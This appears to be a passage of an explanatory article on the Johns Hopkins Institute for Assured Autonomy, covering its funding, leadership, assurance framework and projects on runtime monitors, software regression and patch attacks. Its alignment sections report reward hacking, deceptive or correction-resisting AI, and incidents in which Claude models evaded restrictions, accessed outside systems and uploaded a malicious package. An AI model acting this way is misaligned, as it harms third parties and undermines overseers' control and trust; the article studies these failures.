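# The Johns Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy and its work on the safety of autonomous and AI systems

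## What is the Institute for Assured Autonomy, and who runs and funds it?

The Johns Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy (IAA) is a university research institute in Baltimore, Maryland. It funds and promotes work meant to give people good grounds for trusting machines that act with little human supervision, such as self-driving cars, drones, surgical robots and the software that controls road traffic. The university's Whiting School of Engineering runs it jointly with the Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), a large Johns Hopkins research laboratory in Laurel, Maryland, that works mainly for US defence and space agencies. The university committed $30 million to the institute in 2020. Most accounts of what has happened since come from Johns Hopkins itself.

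An autonomous system makes decisions independently or with minimal human supervision. Lanier Watkins, a cybersecurity researcher at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), has described a scale of autonomy that runs from level one, where a person must intervene directly, to level four, where the machine creates and approves its own rules. He complained to APL in 2022 that everyone "wants to be at level four right away".

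Many of these systems rely on machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data and uses them to predict or decide. In one kind, reinforcement learning, the system learns a course of action from rewards and penalties. Assurance means justified confidence that a system will perform as expected, which is hard to get when behaviour is learned. An engineer can put a conventional machine into a given mode and check that it does what the design requires. Cara LaPointe, one of the institute's first two directors, explained to Peter Donaldson in *Dr. Cara LaPointe* that with a learning system, engineers often cannot predict where the limits of safe operation lie, because of rare cases that nobody knew existed.

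### A university school and a defence laboratory

APL dates from 1942, when the US government was bringing university scientists into the war effort. It developed the proximity fuze, which detonates a shell as it nears its target, and later worked on guided missiles and missile defence for the Navy. It also builds spacecraft for NASA, including the one that struck an asteroid in 2022 to change its orbit. APL is a not-for-profit organisation with more than 8,800 staff and a budget of about $2.1 billion.

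The Navy sponsors APL as a university-affiliated research center, a laboratory that belongs to a university but maintains particular engineering and research skills for the Department of Defense under a long-term relationship. APL's main customers are government agencies, and some of its work is classified.

The engineering school contributes professors and students, and it owns the former silver factory in Baltimore that the institute chose as its headquarters. APL contributes engineers who build and test systems for government users. It is also much larger than the institute. In a 2020 job advertisement, *Executive Director, JHU Institute for Assured Autonomy Bloomberg Distinguished Professor*, Johns Hopkins put the laboratory's operating budget at over $1.9 billion, more than sixty times the total set aside for the institute.

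### The founding and the $30 million

Anton (Tony) Dahbura and John Forte developed the vision for the institute together. Dahbura is a computer scientist who was then executive director of the university's Information Security Institute, and Forte is a former APL executive. Work began before the large funding commitment. LaPointe took up her post in January 2019, and that year the institute partnered with the Association for Unmanned Vehicle Systems International, the main trade body for drones and other uncrewed vehicles.

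The $30 million came from the university president's office, according to LaPointe, Dahbura and colleagues (2021) in *The Johns Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy*. The institute therefore did not depend at first on a defence contract or an outside donor. Its leaders then called for proposals from across the university and chose ten two-year projects, which started in early 2020. That October, Johns Hopkins APL's *Johns Hopkins Institute Works to Assure the Nation's AI and Autonomous Systems* introduced the projects to the drone industry and said they would "transform the industry and society".

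The projects ranged from drone traffic control to bias in medical software. Each had at least one leader from APL and one from the engineering school, which also made the institute's two parent organizations work together. A project on policy for self-driving cars also had two leaders from the university's school of public health.

Johns Hopkins APL reported in *Johns Hopkins Researchers Advancing Safety of AI and Autonomous Machines in Society* (2021) that the ten projects shared $6.5 million over two years. That averages $325,000 per project per year, probably enough for a few researchers at American salaries and overheads. The total is only about 22% of the $30 million.

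It is unclear what happened to the other $23.5 million. LaPointe and Dahbura's 2021 article described plans for large demonstrations in autonomous vehicles, safe cities and health care, along with education, partnerships and help for new companies, but gave no budget for any of them. The institute later made another set of awards, called Challenge Grants, but its Bluesky posts (Johns Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy, 2025) describe the teams' work without stating amounts. Johns Hopkins appears not to have published a breakdown of the spending or announced a renewal of the funding. Its 2020 and 2021 announcements did not specify a period for the $30 million, so an outsider cannot tell whether the institute is using the original sum, a new one or outside grants.

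### Who has led it

Dahbura and LaPointe led the institute from the start as co-directors, one from each parent organisation. Dahbura's field is computer security. LaPointe spent more than two decades in the Navy. She researched underwater robot navigation as a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, and later served as chief of staff to the Navy official responsible for unmanned systems. At APL she also managed a programme on assured intelligent systems. David Silberberg, an assistant programme manager at the laboratory, became research director and oversaw the ten projects.

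The pair were running the institute in what they called its formative stage, until the university could appoint an executive director. In its job advertisement of October 2020, the university meant to balance the institute's two parent organisations. The engineering school would employ the director, who would hold appointments in both organisations and teach undergraduates. The director would also have to qualify for access to classified information, which limited the post to US citizens.

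James Bellingham was chosen to lead the institute in May 2021. He is a physicist by training and a pioneer of autonomous underwater vehicles, small robot submarines that survey the sea without a pilot. He founded MIT's laboratory for these vehicles, held leading posts at Bluefin Robotics, which makes them, and at the Monterey Bay Aquarium Research Institute, and came to Baltimore from Woods Hole. Johns Hopkins APL's *Marine Robotics Pioneer Bellingham to Lead Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy* credits him with two dozen expeditions. This experience is directly relevant to assurance because radio hardly carries through seawater, so an operator can seldom step in when such a vehicle goes wrong.

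He also knew the military side well from chairing the Naval Research Advisory Committee. At Johns Hopkins he became a senior adviser in APL's asymmetric operations division, where his task was to advance government and defence innovations. In November 2021 the university made him a Bloomberg Distinguished Professor, according to Johns Hopkins APL's *IAA Executive Director Bellingham Joins Johns Hopkins as Bloomberg Distinguished Professor*. A gift from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, supports these professorships, so the institute may not have had to pay the full cost of his.

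Dahbura and LaPointe stayed on as co-directors under him. LaPointe still held the post in March 2023, according to *Cara LaPointe* (2023), a biography from USGIF, a geospatial intelligence association. She has since left. She went from APL to the Department of the Navy as its Director of Strategic Assessment and is now Director of Analysis at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), according to her staff page there, CSET's *Cara LaPointe*.

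For the other posts, the latest public evidence is from 2025 or earlier. Bellingham is listed as executive director in the programme of *Humans in an Autonomous and Robotic World* (2025), a workshop on space robotics that Mark Shelhamer and three Johns Hopkins colleagues organised that December. By then he was also director of research for safety and assurance at the Johns Hopkins Data Science and AI Institute (2025), a separate body within the university. In July 2025 the Institute for Assured Autonomy still described Dahbura as part of the institute, without giving his title. Silberberg does not appear in the public record of the institute after 2021. Johns Hopkins seems to have announced no successor to LaPointe, so Bellingham was probably still in charge in 2026, but it is uncertain who else shared the leadership.

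### Seminars, a conference and scholarships

The institute started a monthly speaker series for the university in its first years and was still running seminars in late 2025. That autumn's speakers included Anqi Liu, a Johns Hopkins computer scientist, on making decisions when conditions differ from those in the training data, and Sharon Gannot of Bar-Ilan University on robots that care for old people. Graduate students gave five-minute talks on AI and assurance at an event in October. The institute posts seminar recordings on YouTube.

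The institute's conference began in 2019 as a meeting for Johns Hopkins staff. In March 2022 it became the IEEE International Conference on Assured Autonomy, an online event that the institute and APL held with IEEE, the world's largest professional association for engineers. LaPointe argued for it by saying that people working on different aspects of the problem rarely shared what they knew.

APL hosted the next edition, in June 2023. The call for papers for the conference, known as ICAA, focused on detecting, responding to and recovering from failures of safety, security and privacy in autonomous systems. The third conference moved to Vanderbilt University in Nashville in October 2024, though its chair still came from APL. By then ICAA also invited papers on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend, and on foundation models, the large general-purpose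 models behind today's chatbots. The Institute for Software Integrated Systems confirms in *ICAA 2024 hosted by VU-ISIS* that the Nashville meeting took place. There seems to have been no later edition, and it is not known whether the conference has ended or only paused.

The institute also takes part in CyberCorps, a federal programme that pays for cybersecurity degrees in return for an equal period of cybersecurity work for a federal, state, local or tribal government. In May 2022 the National Science Foundation renewed the university's CyberCorps grant under the title "From Cybersecurity to Assured Autonomy". The students take a master's degree in security informatics. Under the plan, the institute would link that degree to the university's AI research through seminars, courses, projects and mentors. The grant describes assured autonomy as a merger of cybersecurity and AI. The institute's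 own statements use the term more broadly, with three "pillars" that cover technology, the surroundings in which machines operate, and policy.

The government has more than doubled the grant since 2022, from about $1.5 million to $3.35 million, and extended it by a year to April 2028, according to *CyberCorps Scholarship for Service (Renewal)*, an entry on HigherGov, a website that tracks federal awards. The grant goes to the university, and there is no published figure for the institute's share. The total is more than half of what the institute spent on its first ten projects. The grant is the clearest evidence of outside funding for work the institute takes part in.

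### The question of independence

The institute studies whether autonomous machines deserve trust, which is awkward because APL, a parent of the institute, helps deliver such machines to the armed forces. APL's sponsors want systems that work and that they can put into service. An institute close to them might study how to make a military system reliable without asking whether anyone should use it. Even if it did ask, outsiders could not check its answer where the work is classified.

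The links are close. Bellingham advises an APL division on defence innovation, LaPointe came from the Navy and went back to work for it, and Silberberg was an APL manager. Researchers at the laboratory's Intelligent Systems Center, who work on AI for national security, collaborate closely with the institute, according to Johns Hopkins APL's *Robust and Resilient AI*. The institute also funded a graphical display for a tool that the laboratory and the US government had developed to test autonomous vehicles, including uncrewed ships.

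None of this shows that a sponsor has shaped a finding. The university provided the founding money, the engineering school employs the executive director, and none of the first ten projects was about a weapon. These protections are real but partial, since Johns Hopkins described no outside board or similar check on the institute's choice of research in its 2020 and 2021 announcements.

Johns Hopkins argues that the joint arrangement is useful. LaPointe and colleagues call APL a natural "bridge between academia, government, and industry". The job advertisement promised work ranging from basic research to fielding and validating real systems, a range few engineering schools could manage alone. Johns Hopkins APL's *University Collaborations* likewise presents joint work with the university as a way to turn basic research into practical solutions. Bellingham has stressed the variety of people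 involved, and said that conversations with Johns Hopkins colleagues often changed how he thought about a problem.

The argument is strong for engineering, because assurance methods are of little use until someone tries them on working machines, and APL has the machines and the customers. It is weaker for the institute's policy work, where readers want to know that the advice would be the same even if the Department of Defense disliked it.

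## What does the institute mean by assurance, and how does it relate to AI safety?

*IAA Report on AI Safety and Assurance*, an unfinished draft by Wang and Englander from about 2021, describes a method of assurance that engineers used long before machines could learn. Designers work with experts in the field to list everything that could go wrong. They design the system to avoid those failures, and with ordinary software they can often prove mathematically that it meets certain requirements. They then test it in realistic conditions and fix the problems they find. If a problem has no good fix, they restrict where or how people may use the system. An aircraft autopilot, for example, only has to handle runways and open air.

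The term "assured autonomy" predates the institute. DARPA, the US defence research agency, was presenting a programme of that name in August 2017. It was already clear that testing alone would not be enough. In the agency's briefing on the programme, *Assured Autonomy*, Neema (2017) cited a RAND Corporation report on self-driving cars to argue that traditional testing would take 11 billion miles, 500 years and $6 billion. According to the programme's web page, also titled *Assured Autonomy*, existing methods assume that a system stops learning once it is in use. DARPA instead wanted "continual assurance", in which engineers would give a provisional assurance at the design stage, then keep checking and revising it while the system operated.

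### Four demands and three pillars

In their 2021 article, LaPointe and colleagues set four requirements for autonomous systems. The systems must be safe and reliable in uncontrolled, real-world conditions. They must be secure and resilient against attacks, including hacking and small changes to a stop sign that make a car misread it. They must fit in predictably with people, other machines and older technology. And they must be ethical and benefit everyone, including the most vulnerable.

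The article groups these demands under three pillars. Technology covers safety, reliability and security. The ecosystem, meaning the surroundings in which machines operate, covers integration with people and older technology. Policy and governance covers ethics and social benefit.

LaPointe and colleagues argue that dealing with such concerns piecemeal will not work, because the pillars interact. In their fictional scenario, set in Baltimore in 2035, software recognises two gunmen at a railway station and locks the doors around them. They ask what would happen if the locks also trapped the victims inside. Better image recognition would reduce that risk but not remove it. Someone would also have to work out how people could override the locks, and whether a machine should have the power to lock people in at all.

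The story is plausible, but it is not evidence from a real system. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) give the argument some support in *Assured Autonomy*, a report on a series of workshops that an APL researcher helped to organise. They found that requirements for safety, security and privacy affect one another, so neglecting one can hold back the others. Requirements can also conflict. For example, engineers can trace a failure more easily if a machine always does the same thing in the same state, but some tasks may require it to take calculated risks.

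Piecemeal work may still succeed despite these interactions. Commercial flying became very safe largely through individual fixes, many of them made after accidents. The institute's first ten projects were also separate, with five under technology, two under ecosystem and three under policy and governance. Only one of the policy and governance projects was mainly about policy. Another developed algorithms for fairness and privacy, and the third, about robots that move among people, would fit at least as well under ecosystem.

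For an engineer, the framework is mainly a checklist of things to consider. LaPointe was more practical when she spoke to Donaldson. She said that developers must decide at the start whether engineers need to be able to follow the reasoning behind a system's decisions, a property called explainability, because the answer affects the whole design. She also said that a machine's requirements should reflect what people need in order to trust it. She wanted tools for checking training data and for measuring how confident a system should be in its reading of a situation. Since she thought no design could remove all the risk, she also wanted monitors for systems in operation.

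This advice is sensible, but the framework leaves the hardest decisions open: how much confidence is enough, who decides, and which demand takes priority when two conflict. For instance, a drone that broadcasts its position is easier for other aircraft to avoid but also easier for an attacker to find. LaPointe herself said that standards like those for certified aircraft would first need a lot of fundamental research. Topcu and colleagues likewise thought the lack of clear requirements was a major obstacle to verifying autonomous systems.

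### Why learned systems are hard to assure

The Wang and Englander draft is more technical. I-Jeng Wang is an APL researcher who co-led the institute's project on robots that move among people. He and Aryeh Englander planned 22 chapters after an overview but completed only the one on specification problems. The draft's pages carry the institute's name, and its intended readers include the institute's leaders and project managers. The institute does not seem to have published a finished version, so the draft is better evidence of what researchers close to the institute thought than of any official position.

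Wang and Englander take their definition of assurance from the University of York in England, and they give several reasons why machine learning makes assurance harder to achieve. The first is that it is hard to list everything that could go wrong. A self-driving car in a busy city, for example, meets more unusual situations than any group of experts could write down.

A learning system's solutions are also hard to predict, because the algorithm searches an enormous number of possibilities. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that professional observers mistook for a coding error. The move helped AlphaGo win the game, but an equally unexpected action by a self-driving car could be dangerous.

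Engineers cannot easily predict what an AI system will do by looking inside it. The largest neural networks in 2021 already had billions of adjustable numbers, far too many for a person to understand. Some systems continue to learn after deployment, so the system in use may differ from the one engineers tested. AI systems that interact with each other and with people can also produce behaviour that nobody would predict from studying each system separately.

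A common result is failure under distribution shift, when the situations in which a system is used differ from those it was trained on. LaPointe gave Donaldson the example of an underwater vehicle that is trained in the Caribbean and then used in the Arctic. More training data helps, but no dataset covers every situation. Researchers have therefore tried to build systems that detect when their outputs are uncertain, or that adapt what they learned in one setting to another.

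An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a machine-learning system makes a mistake. Tiny changes to an image can be enough. Researchers identified this weakness in neural networks in 2013 and at first treated it as a security problem. They later found that unaltered natural images can cause similar mistakes, so a system can fail in this way even when no one is attacking it.

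Engineers look for such failures through testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). Verification checks that a system meets its stated requirements, and validation checks that it performs as its users expect and serves their needs. Wang and Englander thought that TEVV would have to rely more on people who deliberately try to break a system, better audit trails and new ways to prove properties of neural networks. They also hoped that progress in understanding how these networks work internally would help.

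### Specification problems

A system can pass verification but fail validation when it achieves its stated objective in a way its designers did not intend. Wang and Englander call this a specification problem. Designers can seldom write down everything they want, so they choose a proxy that is easier to measure and usually tracks the real goal. A powerful algorithm may then find ways to increase the proxy without advancing the goal.

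The draft's main example is a boat-racing game that OpenAI described in 2016. Researchers used reinforcement learning to train a system to get the highest possible score. Human players get most of their points by trying to win, but the game also gives points for hitting certain waypoints. The system found a place where it could circle forever, hitting the same waypoints, and never finished the race.

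To see why, suppose that finishing earns 1,000 points once, while circling earns 50 points every five seconds. After 100 seconds, circling has earned as much as finishing, and after five minutes it has earned three times as much. A system that learns only from points will therefore tend to learn to circle.

A designer who noticed this might raise the prize for finishing to 4,000 points, which is more than five minutes of circling would earn. The best strategy would then be to circle for as long as possible and cross the line just before time ran out. To get an ordinary race, the designer would have to change which actions earn points as well as how many points they earn.

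A system can achieve the purpose of its task and still have a specification problem. A robot may cross a room as intended but knock things over on the way because nobody told it not to. Wang and Englander also count some cases of bias as specification problems, such as when a Google image-recognition program labelled some black people as gorillas in 2015. They attribute this partly to an objective based on average accuracy across all categories, under which this mistake counted no more than any other.

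The traditional remedy is to test the system, restrict it to conditions where it is safe, and add monitors and failsafes. Since nobody can test everything a learning system might do, some researchers have tried to have the system infer its objective from people instead of writing the objective down themselves.

In imitation learning, the system copies how people do a task. A boat trained on recordings of human races would probably head for the finish. But people cannot demonstrate every situation the system will meet, and a system that copies them generally cannot outperform them.

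Reward learning is meant to overcome this limit. The system infers the objective from people's choices and then finds its own way to achieve it, so a boat that inferred players want to win might find a faster route than any player took. The best-known version, inverse reinforcement learning, uses demonstrations. Other versions use instructions in ordinary language or people's comparisons between options.

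The weak point is the assumption that people know the true objective and act to achieve it, which Wang and Englander doubted given what psychologists know about human thinking. For example, a player who detours to collect waypoints for fun could teach the boat the wrong goal.

In ordinary reward learning, the system first learns the objective and then pursues it alone. In an assistance game, a person helps the system to learn the objective and carry out the task at the same time, so the person can correct a misunderstanding partway through. However, assistance games usually rely on the same assumption about people. Most of the research by 2021 also involved one person and one machine, whereas a self-driving car has to deal with passengers and pedestrians who want different things.

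Other researchers have kept the main objective and added a penalty for side effects, such as changing the surroundings or making other goals harder to reach. This could stop the robot from breaking a vase without a specific rule about vases. Wang and Englander do not discuss the limits of this approach in detail, but the robot may do nothing if the penalty is too high, and will still break the vase if it is too low. A penalty would also do little to correct the boat's behavior, because the fault is in its main objective.

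### Alignment and resistance to correction

Wang and Englander treated specification problems as closely related to the alignment problem and expected both to become harder as AI improved. They wrote that a correct specification for a very advanced system might require encoding all human preferences, which they considered nearly impossible.

They also considered dangers that engineers who certify aircraft do not normally face. An advanced system may learn to run its own optimisation process while pursuing its objective. Its designers would then have to ensure that both the objective they set and this learned optimiser matched their intentions. A system might also deceive its operators about whether it is aligned, or resist their attempts to correct it, in which case researchers call it incorrigible. A system that can alter the mechanism that generates its rewards might give itself high ones.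 The draft mentions several research programmes on these problems, including one in which AI systems debate each other, but describes the work as at an early stage.

Alignment concerns whether a system has the right goals, while assurance concerns whether people have good reason to rely on it. The two depend on each other. People might be unable to show that a well-aligned system is aligned, and a system could pass every check against a requirement that was wrong from the start. Deception is especially hard to assure against because much of the evidence comes from tests, and a deceptive system might behave well only when it recognises that it is being tested.

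LaPointe and colleagues say little about this. They want people to be able to override a machine, but they do not discuss a machine that resists being overridden. The dangers they describe come mostly from attackers, errors and unpredictable behaviour. The draft is broader because Wang and Englander wanted to combine the work of safety engineers, computer scientists, ethicists and people worried about global catastrophes. They named the institute as one of several organisations trying to bring these groups together.

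### How the 2021 expectations have held up

In 2021 there was comparatively little research on specification problems in language models. Companies now use these models as agents that browse websites and run code, and developers have begun to publish what goes wrong. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several cases involving its model Claude, which exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Claude also worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool.

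These cases came from tests and from use inside Anthropic, which judged their real-world impact to be minimal. As in the boat race, the system pursued its task in a way its designers did not want. Unlike the boat, which broke no rule of its game, Claude sometimes got around a barrier that someone had put there on purpose.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of more serious incidents. In four cases, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic concluded that the models had tended to explain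 away evidence that they were on the real internet, and had kept pursuing the task even when this could do harm.

The incidents support Wang and Englander's doubts about the older method. The tests were supposed to confine the models to a simulation but failed to. Anthropic had also never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality, so its checks before release did not anticipate the behaviour, much as one would expect from the draft.

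The draft's fears about deception and resistance to correction have less support here. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight. But the new monitors it tested, which read a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led them to treat the surroundings as simulated. A model can apparently mislead its overseers without any sign that it meant to.

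Specification problems may also lead to deception. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) studied an experimental model that learned to cheat for rewards during training. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, the model later hid its intentions and sabotaged safety tools, although nobody had trained or instructed it to do either. If this happens widely, a flawed training objective could be a cause of the more alarming behaviour that Wang and Englander discussed separately.

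In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests, whereas a model trying to deceive its testers would be expected to do better in them. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially, and a wrong description had the opposite effect from a correct one. The better results in real use are reassuring, but test scores are weaker evidence for assurance if they can depend on how the model interprets the test's purpose.

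Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations after its October findings. Restricting where a system operates is an old remedy. It should protect other people's websites during tests, but it is much less useful after release because many customers want agents that can use the web.

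## What engineering methods has it funded, and how well do they work?

Seven of the institute's first ten projects were about engineering. They dealt with traffic lights, software updates, unmanned vehicles, image recognition, drone traffic, risk in reinforcement learning, and explanations of AI decisions. The published results are promising, but most come from simulations or standard image datasets.

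The paper on traffic lights carries the institute's name on its first page. The other papers below share researchers and a subject with a funded project, so they are probably connected to it, but this does not prove the institute paid for them.

### A monitor for traffic lights

Runtime assurance means monitoring a system while it operates and switching to a simpler, trusted controller when it nears an unsafe state. The idea dates from the 1990s. It suits machine learning because engineers need to verify only the monitor, the switch and the trusted controller, however complex the learned controller is.

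Yair Amir of the engineering school and Tamim Sookoor of APL led the RADICS project, which applied this idea to traffic control. A learned controller and a conventional one each receive the state of the roads and propose a command. A monitor measures how close the traffic is to breaking a set limit, and a decision module chooses which command to carry out. The module uses the learned controller's commands while traffic is well within the limit. When traffic gets close to the limit, the module switches to the conventional controller's commands until traffic recovers.

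The monitor has to act early because switching takes time. In an invented example, the safe limit is 40 queued cars, the queue grows by five cars a minute, and switching takes two minutes. The queue will grow by ten cars during the switch, so the monitor must act at 30 cars. If the queue could grow by eight cars a minute, the monitor would have to act at 24.

An earlier switch is safer but causes more false alarms. With the threshold at 24, a queue that would have peaked at 27 and cleared by itself now triggers a switch, and the city loses some of the benefit of the learned controller. False alarms can also be dangerous. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) describes an aircraft that steers on the ground using a learned component to find the centre line in camera images. The monitors had to keep the aircraft on the runway or taxiway while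 minimising unnecessary stops on the runway, where a stationary aircraft is in the way of others.

RADICS adds a second monitor meant to estimate the learned controller's confidence. The system switches early when confidence is low and allows the learned controller closer to the limit when it is high. This should also stop the system from switching back and forth when the learned controller keeps failing in the same situation.

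Wheatman, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *RADICS*, tested the method on a simulated grid of four junctions. The conventional controller changed the lights on a fixed timer. The learned controller trained for about a week on traffic of 500 vehicles an hour from each of eight entry roads. The test began with 17 minutes of the same traffic. For the next five minutes, one road stayed at 500 vehicles an hour while the others fell to 100. The original traffic then returned for 20 minutes.

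| Average speed (metres per second) | Familiar traffic | Unfamiliar traffic | Familiar traffic again | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed timer | 5.61 | 5.90 | 5.63 | 5.65 |
| Learned controller alone | 6.23 | 3.42 | 5.47 | 5.53 |
| Learned controller with first monitor | 6.23 | 4.66 | 5.64 | 5.76 |
| RADICS, with both monitors | 6.23 | 5.06 | 5.91 | 5.94 |

The learned controller handled the unfamiliar traffic badly, even though fewer cars should have made it easier. Compared with the timer, the learned controller was slower over the whole run, while RADICS was 5% faster. The monitors therefore made the learned controller worth using. They reduced the slowdown in the unfamiliar traffic, but RADICS was still 14% slower than the timer there.

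This evidence is thin. The researchers tried only one small grid and one unfamiliar pattern, which they chose because they knew the learned controller did badly on it. The monitors measured only average speed, so they could have missed a very long wait on one side street. The second monitor was also simpler than the one in the design. It ran a simulation every ten seconds to forecast the next 100 seconds of traffic, and did not measure the controller's confidence. The test suggests that forecasting helps, but gives no evidence that a neural network's confidence is a useful warning.

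Wheatman and colleagues planned a larger test, but it is unclear whether it took place. Sookoor also co-wrote *Runtime Assurance for Intelligent Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dementyeva, Hickert and colleagues, 2022), but that paper is only two pages long.

RADICS works only if no single decision can cause total failure and a safe fallback exists. If one decision could cause total failure, the safe controller would have to be in charge all the time. Wheatman and colleagues thought the first condition probably ruled out self-driving cars. Where nobody can prove that a fallback is safe, they suggest using whatever method people already accept, so that the new system should fail no more often than the old one. That is reasonable for traffic lights, but a new kind of machine may have no accepted method to fall back on. Collins Aerospace also asked whether the monitor and fallback can be simpler to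 verify than the learned component. For example, a fallback that keeps an aircraft on the taxiway must still detect where the taxiway is.

NASA has since tested runtime assurance in drone flights. In the tests described by Ancel et al. (2024), safety functions ran independently of the autopilot, assessed risk in real time, and could carry out an emergency plan automatically or through the pilot. NASA researchers have also worked on verifying the safety mechanism itself, in Slagel, White and colleagues' *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS* (2024). In a conference talk, Feng (2025) argued that machines with AI components need such mechanisms.

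The method is less suited to AI agents that use computers. A single action can do lasting harm, as when Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package, and often no conventional program could take over the task. Stopping the agent may be the only fallback, and it helps only if the monitor acts before the harmful step.

### Comparing software versions

Developers update autonomous software often, and a change that fixes one failure can cause another. Suppose an update to a self-driving car reduces failures from five to three in 1,000 tests, and all three occur in the 50 rainy-night tests, which the old version passed. The overall failure rate has fallen from 0.5% to 0.3%, but the rate on rainy nights has risen from zero to 6%. A team that looked only at the overall rate would release a car that is more dangerous on rainy nights.

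In *Identifying Performance Regression Conditions for Testing & Evaluation of Autonomous Systems* (2021), Paul Stankiewicz of APL and Marin Kobilarov of the engineering school presented a way they had developed to find such changes. Stankiewicz developed it further in his doctoral thesis, *Path Planning and Performance Evaluation Strategies for Marine Robotic Systems* (2022), which acknowledges financial support from APL but does not mention the institute.

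Engineers first choose which conditions to vary, such as another ship's speed and course, and select a formula to score each simulated run. The program runs a batch of simulations and fits a statistical model that predicts scores in untested conditions. It uses these predictions to choose the next batch, concentrating on likely failures while still sampling other conditions.

Because two versions tend to fail in different places, they end up with different sets of tests. The program therefore predicts how each version would have scored on the other's tests. It subtracts the old version's score from the new version's to estimate the change on every test. It then groups the drops by size and by the conditions in which they occur, so engineers can examine a few new weaknesses instead of thousands of scores.

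Stankiewicz tried this on software that steers a 29-foot boat under the international rules for avoiding collisions. In 3,000 simulated encounters with one other vessel, the boat did worst when a fast vessel that ignored the rules overtook it on a nearly parallel course. He changed the software to let the boat exceed its normal speed in an emergency, and its scores in these encounters improved.

The comparison also found a new failure. When the other vessel approached at 11 to 12 metres per second, at an angle between overtaking and crossing, the new version of the boat sped up until the two were travelling side by side, then wavered between passing ahead and turning in a circle. The old version had turned to starboard and let the other vessel pass. The failure occurred only in a small range of conditions and came from a change meant to improve safety, so ordinary testing could easily have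 missed it.

The method cannot find failures that depend on a condition nobody thought to vary. If the tests of the self-driving car had not included rain, they would have missed the new failures. Its results also depend on the scoring formula. For encounters with several vessels, part of Stankiewicz's score came from the same formula that the boat's software used to choose its route. An error in that formula would be a specification problem in the test itself, because the boat could behave badly and still score well.

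Stankiewicz also ran 14 scenarios on the Chesapeake Bay with a real boat, simulated target vessels and a safety pilot. These trials tested how the boat steered, not the method for comparing versions. More broadly, *Regression Testing Optimization for ROS-based Autonomous Systems* (Jiang, Sun and Zheng, 2025), a review of testing for robots that use a common software framework, found that conventional ways of checking updates still face significant difficulties.

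### Proofs for vehicles that learn

Greg Hager, Kobilarov and Aurora Schmidt led VALUES (Verified Assured Learning for Unmanned Embedded Systems). According to LaPointe and colleagues, it was meant to unify physical models, neural networks that keep learning, and formal verification, which uses mathematical proof. The team planned to test its approach on unmanned vehicles. There seem to be no published results under the project's name, so it is unclear how much of this the team achieved.

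An invented example shows how the three parts could fit together. Physics gives a vehicle's stopping distance as its speed squared, divided by twice its braking rate. At 10 metres per second, with braking of 5 metres per second squared, the vehicle stops in 10 metres. If a neural network estimates from recent driving that the braking rate is between 4 and 6, the vehicle needs 12.5 metres at the weakest rate. Engineers could then prove that the vehicle will never hit a stationary obstacle if it always starts to brake at least 12.5 metres away, whatever commands the learned driving software outputs.

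If ice reduces the braking rate to 2.5, the vehicle needs 20 metres to stop and hits the obstacle. The proof is still valid, but its assumption about the braking rate is false. It also assumes that the sensors measure distance correctly and that the brakes respond at once. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017) points out that any guarantee about a system's behaviour requires some knowledge of what causes that behaviour.

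That knowledge can be rough. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017), a review of a related method, describes a small four-rotor drone that used reinforcement learning without crashing, although the safety analysis treated it as a single point. A safety controller took over only when the calculations required it or when new observations reduced confidence in them. A vehicle on ice could likewise brake earlier once it detected wheel slip, though by the first slip it might already be too late.

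Schmidt had already helped to verify a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) cites that work and is part of continuing research on how to prove the safety of systems that adapt.

### Patches and hidden objects

An image-recognition system can fail when something covers part of an object. In a patch attack, an attacker creates an adversarial example by covering part of the object with a small, visible, carefully placed pattern. Alan Yuille, Yinzhi Cao and Philippe Burlina led the institute's project on this problem.

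In *Robustness Out of the Box* (2020), Cosgrove, Kortylewski, Yuille and colleagues tested a defence called a compositional network. This network compares each small region of an image with how that region should look if a given object is present. It also has a model of clutter, learned from images that do not contain the objects. If the clutter model fits a region better, the network ignores that region and classifies the image from the rest. *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) had introduced this design to recognise partly hidden objects.

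The researchers first tested the networks on photographs of everyday objects, with patches covering up to 10% of the image. A single patch fooled an ordinary network on 92% of the images it had previously recognised. Training the network on images with patches cut this to 34%, and the compositional network cut it to 8%. With four patches, attacks succeeded 25% of the time against the compositional network and 80% of the time against the network trained on patches. The defence only slightly reduced accuracy on images without patches, from 98.8% to 98.2%.

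German traffic signs were harder because two signs can differ by a single digit. The patches in this test covered at most 1% of the image. The last column below is each network's ordinary accuracy multiplied by the share of attacks that failed.

| Network | Correct without an attack | Attacks that succeeded | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 90.1% | 9% |
| Trained on patches | 95.5% | 79.9% | 19% |
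| Compositional | 61.7% | 23.7% | 47% |
| Compositional, with extra training on details | 75.9% | 40.6% | 45% |

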